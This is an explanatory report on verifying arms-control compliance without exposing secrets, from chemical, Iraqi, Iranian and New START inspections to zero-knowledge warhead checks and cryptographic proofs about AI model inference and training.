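The treaty protects unrelated secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a chemical on the treaty's lists, so that the result doesn't reveal a company's recipe. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

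Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host shield sensitive items and gives it time to prepare, since it has up to 108 hours after inspectors land in the country to admit them to the site. This delay is easier to accept for chemicals, which leave traces that are hard to remove in that time, than for a missile that could be driven away. No one knows how well the arrangement would work against a determined cheat, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Routine inspections have a better record. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared.

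The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol to add declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, concluded that through the 1990s Washington had passed up the chance of routine inspections mainly to protect its own biodefence programme.

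The two American objections correspond to the floor and the ceiling in Coe and Vaynman's model. A vessel that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small hidden sample can become a large stock within days, so a visit that finds no violation is weak evidence of compliance. To get stronger evidence, inspectors would have to look closely at the work that laboratories most want to keep private.

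### Iraq and the inspectors who listened in

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and tied economic sanctions to its cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, handled the nuclear work, and a new body called UNSCOM handled the rest. Iraq had to prove that it had nothing left, but it had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years after it. The full story came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled the country in 1995.

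By 1996 Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors until the UN withdrew them in December 1998. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman attribute this to what inspectors could also learn about Saddam's security while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal protection. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked involved sites connected to his residences or security.

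Iraq had reason to worry about the inspections. In January 1999, Lippman and Gellman reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces, on and off, for nearly three years. Inspectors at first carried the receivers, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States worked on the recordings. According to Time magazine, an UNSCOM inspector had persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners, which his colleagues carried around Iraq in backpacks.

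That March, The Washington Post reported a second operation, in which American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent UNSCOM's camera images to Baghdad and used them to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* recounts that report and notes that the Clinton administration had already confirmed the earlier radio interception.

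The reason for the eavesdropping is less certain than the fact that it happened. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, quote officials who called the intelligence a byproduct of the search for weapons and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to bring down Saddam. A White House spokesman told CBS News, in *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, that everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM break through Iraq's concealment. Other reports, which the Arms Control Association traces to sources in the UN Secretary-General's office, said the information helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

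Both accounts could be true. If the same men hide the weapons and guard the president, a team that listens in on them to find the weapons will also hear how they guard the president. Even an honest inspector could not have avoided collecting that information, though he could have refused to pass it on.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based on Iraqi records captured after the 2003 invasion, puts less weight on spying. It argues that Iraqi leaders held back mainly because they came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. In a meeting recorded in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. His officials tried to admit only what they thought the inspectors already knew, since each new admission might bring more punishment. The study finds fear of regime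 change a more persuasive explanation for the later 1990s, especially after 1998, when Washington had made it clear that sanctions would last as long as Saddam stayed in power. It found no new evidence for the once-popular theory that he was bluffing to deter Iran or Israel.

The disagreement affects how to design a better inspection. A narrower check or a more independent team could have helped if Iraq mostly feared exposure. But if Iraq saw no reward for honesty, it would have had little reason to cooperate even if inspectors leaked nothing.

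The inspections were useful despite obstruction. Daryl Kimball, introducing the panel in the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, credited UNSCOM and the IAEA with ridding Iraq of most of its prohibited weapons capabilities. But the inspectors could not convince the United States that the job was finished, and it invaded Iraq in 2003.

### Iran after the 2025 strikes

Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement gave inspectors close access to reactors and centrifuge plants, where they would learn little else of military value. It did not give them easy access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defended this limit in 2019, arguing that visits to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later war.

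Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and struck again from 28 February 2026. Iran has not let the IAEA into the bombed sites since the first attack, as Associated Press reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. It should be checking Iran's most highly enriched uranium every month, but it cannot say what has become of a stock of about 441 kilograms. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, says this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them.

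Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks. In a letter, it also mentioned a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and insisted that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit what the agency learns. Iran's envoy said that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

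Grossi, the head of the UN nuclear watchdog, said around the time of an October Security Council meeting that Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The agency has also suggested gradual steps and says it can return at short notice.

Iranian officials have at times gone further and accused the agency of passing information to the attackers. The November letter, as the Associated Press describes it, expresses a fear of misuse but offers no evidence of a past leak. The main enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for more than a decade, so attackers didn't need inspectors to locate them, although details of a plant's layout could still help them bomb it. Inspectors were working in Iran when the first strikes began. Whether or not inspections contributed to the strikes, the danger of an attack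 on a state open to inspection is what limits how much inspection a state will accept in Coe and Vaynman's model.

The attack also deprived the outside world of information. Shortly before the strikes, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started but cancelled, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

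### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Visits stopped in 2020 during the pandemic. Russia suspended its information sharing a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*.

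The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has less reason to accept limits, since it has a little over 600 warheads while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, as Associated Press pointed out in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

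Fear of what inspectors might see had little to do with any of this. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how they would enforce one.

### Who decides how much checking is enough

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who studied the test-ban talks, thinks the main obstacle is usually domestic politics. She argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that no technical calculation can settle how much checking is adequate. Supporters of a treaty will accept less checking than its opponents, so the standard a government brings to the talks depends on whose support it needs. This helps explain the quarrel over whether to allow three inspections or seven. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and the number of inspections can be a political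 bargain even if it doesn't match any real threshold of detection.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics hinders arms control only because the transparency-security tradeoff is usually severe. If inspections revealed nothing a rival could exploit, each side could grant whatever access the other side's most suspicious politicians demanded.

That works for sceptics who could be satisfied, but not for opponents who ask for inspections in order to sink a treaty, because they can always ask for more. American officials at times proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Still, the INF talks suggest that fear of exposure mattered even when an offer was tactical. When the Soviet Union began to accept, the Americans withdrew their own proposal, because they had secrets in their factories too. Domestic politics seems to have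 played a large part in setting the minimum level of checking, and fear of exposure in setting the maximum.

The cases can't show how often the tradeoff prevents a deal, because Coe and Vaynman chose them to cover different periods, weapons and kinds of state. The arms races involved account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they are important, but they aren't a representative sample. Cases where nobody proposed a treaty are missing altogether, because they left no recorded objections to inspections. An analysis in War on the Rocks looks beyond the American and Russian experience and finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

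Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is two pairs of Cold War talks in which the same governments first failed to agree and later succeeded. But in each pair, something besides inspection also changed between the talks. The Soviet Union had caught up in missiles before SALT I, and it had a new leader before the INF Treaty. British and American archives contain frank internal discussions of what inspectors might find, but comparable Soviet papers are scarcer. Much of the evidence for Soviet fears therefore comes from public statements, which may not show real fear, because a government that disliked a treaty for other reasons could also have complained about spies.

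## Checking a nuclear warhead without learning its design

The treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which are easier to count than warheads. A New START inspector could count the covered shapes on top of a missile but did not confirm that any of them was a real warhead. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need inspectors to confirm this, because a state could hand over a convincing fake and keep the real weapon.

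The state that owns the warhead, usually called the host, is the prover, and the inspector is the verifier. Radiation measurements can expose a fake, but they can also reveal what a real weapon contains and how its parts are arranged. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping that information from inspectors. Many argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars nuclear states from helping others get nuclear weapons, forbids sharing the information. Nuclear states also fear that sharing it would weaken their deterrent.

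A good check has to catch two broad kinds of fake warhead. A host can put a cheap material in the right shape, or put the right material in a shape that would not work as a weapon, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017).

### A box with two lights

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this problem with an information barrier, which measures a secret object and shows the inspector only whether it passed or failed, typically with a green or red light.

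The box can run either of two tests. An attribute check tests whether the object has certain agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the two sides have settled the thresholds, the host knows exactly which substitutions will pass. The list of properties may also reveal something about real warheads.

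A template check compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. This is harder to fool and can tell one type of warhead from another. But the recording is secret, so the two sides must store it where the inspector can't read it and the host can't replace it.

Both sides have to trust the same information barrier, whichever test it runs. The host must be sure that it doesn't leak design information, and the inspector must be sure that the green light comes from a real measurement and not from a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that nobody had demonstrated a barrier that met both conditions after almost thirty years of research.

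### What the joint trials found

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to put plutonium from weapons programmes under international monitoring while its properties were still classified. Their Trilateral Initiative settled on three attributes: whether plutonium was present, its mass, and its mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights). VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports on a seminar in Vienna where two former IAEA officials who had worked on the project said it had overcome the technical difficulties. The same account lists as unresolved the problem of how one party could authenticate the equipment without making the others trust it less.

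The project ended before anyone used the method. New governments in Washington and Moscow decided to "call it a success, and walk away", in the words of Thomas Shea, who had run the IAEA's office for the project.

Britain and Norway then tried building a barrier together. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons whose inspectors watched Torland dismantle a mock bomb. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The inspectors put adhesive mixed with glitter on the seals that the host supplied, then photographed the random pattern so they could tell if anyone swapped a seal.

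Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported that the jointly designed barrier gave the correct answer all four times the inspectors used it. The inspectors were highly confident that they had followed one object through the whole process, but they could not confirm that it was the declared weapon in the first place. The two governments called this the initialisation problem.

The design also shows how hard it is to share a device. Before an inspection, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, and could then take the removed one away to examine. After the inspection, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data. The host had reason to keep that module because it had handled the secret measurements, but a cheating host would also be most likely to hide something there.

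In a second exercise in 2010, the host would not discuss how the weapon's container was built and told the inspectors little about the building where they would use the detector. The inspectors could not work out how the host might falsify the measurement, so they left without a plan to prevent this.

Later versions of the barrier measured real plutonium, at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and with standard samples in 2014. They reported only whether the ratio of two isotopes was above a threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still described the device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in the field.

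### Making the box simple enough to trust

One response is to use electronics so simple that little can be hidden in them. Kütt and Glaser built a template barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Enthusiasts have mapped all of the roughly 4,200 transistors in its processor, whereas a modern processor has billions. It is also implausible that a manufacturer forty years ago planted a flaw to defeat an inspection nobody had yet thought of. The machine could detect subtle differences between radioactive test sources in two to three minutes.

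Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, went further and used no processor. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open one by one. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The device counts the neutrons that pass through an object in two agreed energy ranges, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it doesn't. The inspector sees only the two counts.

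The ratio of the counts was 0.372 for a sample of highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a billion trials. The researchers have not yet tested whether the device catches a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. Their argument about checking every part covers the circuit board but not the detector, the cables or the neutron source.

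They also describe a way to share the risk of tampering. The inspecting side supplies several copies of the instrument, and the host takes apart all but two to look for hidden spying equipment. With ten copies, the chance that two doctored ones both escape inspection is 2/(10 × 9), or about 2%. That figure applies only if the spying needs both remaining copies, since a single doctored copy would escape inspection 20% of the time.

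### A picture that comes out blank

An information barrier collects secret design data and then protects it. The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to inspect warheads without collecting that data. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

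Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If Alice has rigged one pair, he has a one in ten chance of leaving it uncounted. She then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob checks that the totals match. He learns almost nothing about how many marbles the bags held because he doesn't know how many were already in those buckets.

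*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies this idea to warheads, using bubbles instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits an array of detectors on the far side. Each detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets, and a neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so a second exposure adds to the first. The tube has no electronics that either side could tamper with.

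The two sides first agree on a total, say 1,200 bubbles, which is what each detector would show if the beam hit it with nothing in the way. Suppose, using two invented numbers, that a detector would collect 700 bubbles behind one part of a genuine warhead and 400 behind a denser part. The host, working alone, preloads the first detector with 500 bubbles and the second with 800. After the real exposure, both detectors show about 1,200 bubbles, as do all the others. The inspector could have predicted this uniform result before the inspection.

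The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count that averages 1,200 typically varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200. If the host could add exactly 500 bubbles every time, only the other 700 would vary, by about 26, and an inspector who saw enough results could work out the 700 from the smaller spread. So the host makes the preload with neutrons too, and the combined variation from the two exposures matches that of a bare detector.

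The inspector guards against cheating by choosing which detectors go behind which object. Suppose the inspector has a reference warhead, which he believes is real, and a suspect object, which is a fake. If the host preloads both arrays to suit a real warhead, the test will detect the fake. The host's best option is to preload one array to suit the fake, but the inspector then has an even chance of putting that array behind the real warhead, in which case neither picture will be blank.

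A host with a 50% chance of getting away with cheating in one round has a 25% chance over two rounds and a 1 in 32 chance over five, provided the host prepares new detectors and the inspector makes a new choice each round. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

Real measurements are noisy, so an inspector may miss a mismatch. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, work out the odds with several objects. If there are n objects including the reference, and an inspector misses a mismatch with probability β, a cheating host escapes one round with a probability of at most

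1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects, a host might as well make all nine suspects fake. It goes undetected if the one honest set of detectors is placed behind the reference, which happens one time in ten. Otherwise, it goes undetected only if the inspector misses the mismatch. If the chance of a miss, β, is 10%, the host's total chance of going undetected is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. The table assumes that a mismatch is equally easy to miss in every round.

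| Rounds | Chance of escape, one suspect and no missed mismatches | Chance of escape, nine suspects and 10% of mismatches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 2 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.02% |

The host's secrets are safe only if each preload suits the object. Otherwise, features of the object appear in the picture, so a host that cheats risks exposing design information as well as the cheating. Philippe and colleagues count this as a deterrent, but an honest host could also expose part of a real design by preparing one set of detectors badly.

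### Tests on cubes and metal plates

The 2014 results came from calculations. Philippe and colleagues then built a small version, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of the warhead. They arranged the cubes under a hood, placed seven bubble detectors behind them, and added up ten exposures to reach about 1,191 bubbles per detector.

An arrangement identical to the reference gave a flat result, and chance alone would produce deviations at least as large 47% of the time. The detectors easily caught three altered arrangements: one reversed left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. Swapping a single steel cube for aluminium was harder to detect. A genuine object would deviate that much about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for changes of that size. They used one neutron energy and viewed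 the objects from one angle, whereas a real inspection would vary both.

Fast neutrons can pass through two different materials in much the same way, so a well-chosen substitute might pass inspection under this approach. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT (2016) propose a method that is better at identifying materials. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the object and onto a foil whose exact make-up only the host knows. Each isotope absorbs photons at its own energies, so the object removes some of the photons that would have made the foil glow. Detectors shielded from the object record only the foil's glow. In simulations, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a standard set of fakes more than 99.9% of the time.

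The inspector cannot easily work out what is in the object from the glow, because the glow also depends on the foil. But if the foil stays the same, a genuine object should produce the same glow as the template. The foil therefore serves a similar purpose to the random number that the prover adds to a file before fingerprinting it.

Vavrek and colleagues tested this with plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic, and with fakes in which lead replaced some or all of the uranium. They set the alarm to trigger at a difference of three standard deviations from the template. Fakes with all their uranium replaced differed by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half replaced differed by 4.6. A second measurement of the genuine object differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed overnight. Measuring each object took about an hour. Real warheads are thicker, and measuring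 them with the same equipment would in some cases take thousands of times longer. The researchers estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million could reduce this to between 15 minutes and five hours per view.

With this method, the inspector sees a whole spectrum and not just a verdict, so Vavrek and colleagues say it is not strictly zero-knowledge. An inspector might combine several features of the spectrum to estimate what the object contains. Their remedy is to put extra plates of unknown thickness in the beam, so that any such estimate would cover the warhead and the plates together and give only an upper limit for the warhead. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a similar scheme that uses neutrons. Kowitt and colleagues combined that scheme with their simple circuit,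 so that the foil hides the warhead's composition and the circuit reduces the spectrum to two numbers.

### Finding one real warhead

All these comparisons need a reference object that the inspector believes is real. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser told Princeton University. The usual proposal is for inspectors to arrive unannounced, choose a missile on active duty and take a warhead from it, since a state would presumably not rely on fakes for its own defence. This is plausible for deployed weapons but less so for old types already retired to storage, which are among the most likely to be dismantled. Someone must also guard the reference object from then on. Vavrek and colleagues leave the question open because answering it would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

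In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose verifying warheads without a reference. They argue that a template can leak secrets and can verify only warheads of the same design. They would instead train a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise real warheads in general. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that only the first step of the scheme was complete in May 2025, and that the team said it could not disclose specific data because warhead designs are classified. An inspector would therefore have to trust a network without seeing what it had learned from, which raises the problem of trusting the box again.

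Who should build the equipment is also unsettled. Goldston argues in the American Physical Society's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that the two sides should develop it together, so that each recognises the equipment that arrives. Britain and Norway reached a similar view, but they are allies with no reason to sabotage each other's work. Even between allies, trust can be fragile. In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, participants' trust in the process was easy to disrupt, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

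No state has adopted any of these methods. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no state had tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another. Diplomats were still practising in tabletop exercises that year, such as the one described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). The published experiments used cubes, plates and foils, and weapons laboratories would have to test the methods on classified objects before a government could rely on them. Governments have little reason to pay for those tests now that New START has expired and no successor is under negotiation.

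### Warheads and files

Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs for digital data, and Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe adapting them to physical objects. Some parts of the warhead protocol are easier in software. The host of a warhead inspection has to prepare its detectors before the inspector chooses and keep them covered until the exposure is over, whereas a prover with a file can fix its contents with a hash commitment and let the verifier choose afterwards which part to check. Comparing two digital fingerprints is also exact, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for noise or repeat the test.

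Two warheads of the same type differ slightly, and a template check can allow for this. A fingerprint of an AI model can't allow for small differences, because any change to the model completely changes the fingerprint. It can confirm that a model is the one an auditor examined earlier, but it can't show that another model is a lightly altered copy.

The biggest difference between warheads and software is that software can be copied perfectly. A warhead is in one place, so inspectors can seal its container, follow it through dismantlement and know that the host has one fewer. Inspectors who watch a company delete a model can't tell from that whether it has kept another copy. The glitter seals worked because nobody could reproduce the pattern, and a file has no comparable feature. Copying also makes a leak worse for the prover, since a verifier who obtains a model's parameters has the working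 model, while one who learns a warhead's composition still has to build the weapon.

Arms control could use both kinds of check. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype in which states commit to records of their warheads and prove that their totals comply with a treaty without revealing sensitive operational details. The prototype supports a Russian standard for hash functions, which compute digital fingerprints of data, and combines different hash functions so neither side has to rely on the other's alone. Inspectors would still have to check that a listed warhead is real.

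Software has a similar gap between a record and the object it describes. Unlike a warhead inspector, who can see the container in the beam, a verifier who holds an AI model's fingerprint cannot see which model is producing the answers. The verifier therefore needs separate evidence that it is the model the prover committed to.

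## Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models and code

A zero-knowledge proof can supply some of that evidence. It lets a model's owner show that a particular answer came from the weights (the model's parameters) the owner committed to, without revealing them to the verifier.

### Proving that a timetable has no clashes

A zero-knowledge proof must meet three conditions. Completeness means an honest prover with a true claim can convince the verifier. Soundness means a prover with a false claim will almost certainly fail, whatever it tries. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

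*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) illustrates the first two conditions with an organiser who checks a conference timetable against one requirement picked at random. If there are J requirements and the timetable breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1 in J chance of finding a violation.

A standard cryptographic technique adds zero knowledge. Suppose a prover has fitted a set of talks into three time slots, and 20 pairs of talks share a speaker and so must not be in the same slot. The prover wants to show that its timetable works without revealing it. Each round has three steps:

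1. The prover randomly relabels the slots A, B and C, and makes a separate hash commitment to each talk's label.
2. The verifier picks one of the 20 pairs.
3. The prover opens the commitments for those two talks, and the verifier checks that the labels differ.

An honest prover always passes. If the timetable has a clash, the verifier has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding it in each round, so a cheating prover has at most a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing 100 rounds. In each round, an honest prover shows the verifier only two different letters in random order. The verifier could have written these down without the prover's help, which is what cryptographers mean by "learns nothing". The prover must relabel the slots in every round, or the verifier could combine answers from different rounds and work out the timetable.

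With the Fiat–Shamir method, the two sides don't have to exchange messages. The prover computes the verifier's choices by hashing its own commitments, so it can't know the choices before it commits. It could still retry in private until a false proof passed, so real systems aim for an error far below 0.6%.

### From weights to proof

The owner of a model starts by publishing a hash commitment to the weights. The owner usually hashes the weights in pieces, then hashes those hashes together, and so on until a single value remains. This structure lets the owner prove things about one piece without revealing the others.

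Next, the owner has to write the model's computation as equations. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that this is awkward because models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change one word of the output and therefore every word after it. So Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and specifies exactly how to round at each step. Additions and multiplications become equations, and other operations become lookups in a fixed table.

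These equations use clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a large prime, in this case about 2.1 billion. This makes proving fast but could let someone cheat, because an equation can hold on the clock and be false for ordinary numbers. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. To prevent this, Solberg's system also proves that the numbers are too small to wrap.

The prover then runs the model and produces the proof. Checking every multiplication would take the verifier as much computation as running the model, so the proof relies on random checks that cover many multiplications at once. One example, which Zhang and colleagues also use, is Freivalds' check. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, W and X, gives a third table, Y. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether W(Xr) equals Yr. For tables with 1,000 rows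 and columns, computing Y takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes about three million. If Y is wrong anywhere and the verifier draws the numbers in r from the whole clock, the check misses the error at most once in about 2.1 billion tries.

That check still requires W, which here would be the secret weights. Provers therefore use related methods that reduce a claim about a whole table to a claim about a single value, and then prove that this value agrees with the commitment. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also masks the values it reveals with random numbers. The verifier receives the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof, and can check them at any time without the weights.

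### Which claims researchers have proved

Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models most commonly show that a committed model gave a certain output for a certain input. The owner can extend this to a test score by proving the model's answer to each question and then the number of correct answers. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs for several kinds of model.

A proof of training covers how the owner made the model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with models that combine many decision trees, defines it as a proof that the prover knows a dataset that yields the committed model under the stated training procedure. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to further training of an existing language model. Its proof fails if the trainer uses a forbidden example, skips an update or exceeds a quota for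 some type of data.

An owner can also commit to its data and model first and answer auditors' questions later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data and weights, with a proof that the provider did it correctly. The survey also covers Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree was trained under fairness constraints while keeping both the tree and the data confidential.

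Proofs of training are much further from practical use on large models than proofs of single answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, and verification takes under half a second. Those times partly rely on interpolation and cover a challenge of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while training a large model involves trillions.

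### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM could prove that an answer came from a model with 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, then introduced a faster method for small models, which takes about 22 seconds for GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. Two systems from 2026, Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, handle much larger models, each on a single graphics processor, and Solberg compares the two. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves only a random sample of the computation.

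| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | Not after many proofs |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |
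| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | 8 MB | Intended, but the security proof is incomplete |

The zkLLM figures come from tests in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The rows are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things. Sable proves every token of a reply and the rule for when to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, and a reply the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply.

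A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Song reports that a FlashProve proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same text. At these speeds and prices, proofs are practical for an audit or a high-stakes negotiation, but not for every reply from a popular chatbot.

Checks with weaker guarantees require much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that the verifier completes in about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. Secure enclaves, which are areas of a computer that its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter, also require far less computation, but the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip.

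### The committed model and the model in use

A proof about a committed model is of little use to a customer whose queries go to a different one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine give their models dated or numbered versions, and seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model answering customers is the one in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times, although it recorded at least one of those changes in its public changelog. The study relied on public documents and ordinary customer access, so it shows that outsiders can't detect a swap but doesn't establish whether companies have made any in secret.

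Models that people download and run themselves have a similar gap. The developer's signature covers only the original model, but most users run a quantized version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory and is often made by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most popular collections of quantized models and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the file exactly from the original weights. Better records would solve much of this. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details for four of the collections, they could reproduce seven of eight files exactly.

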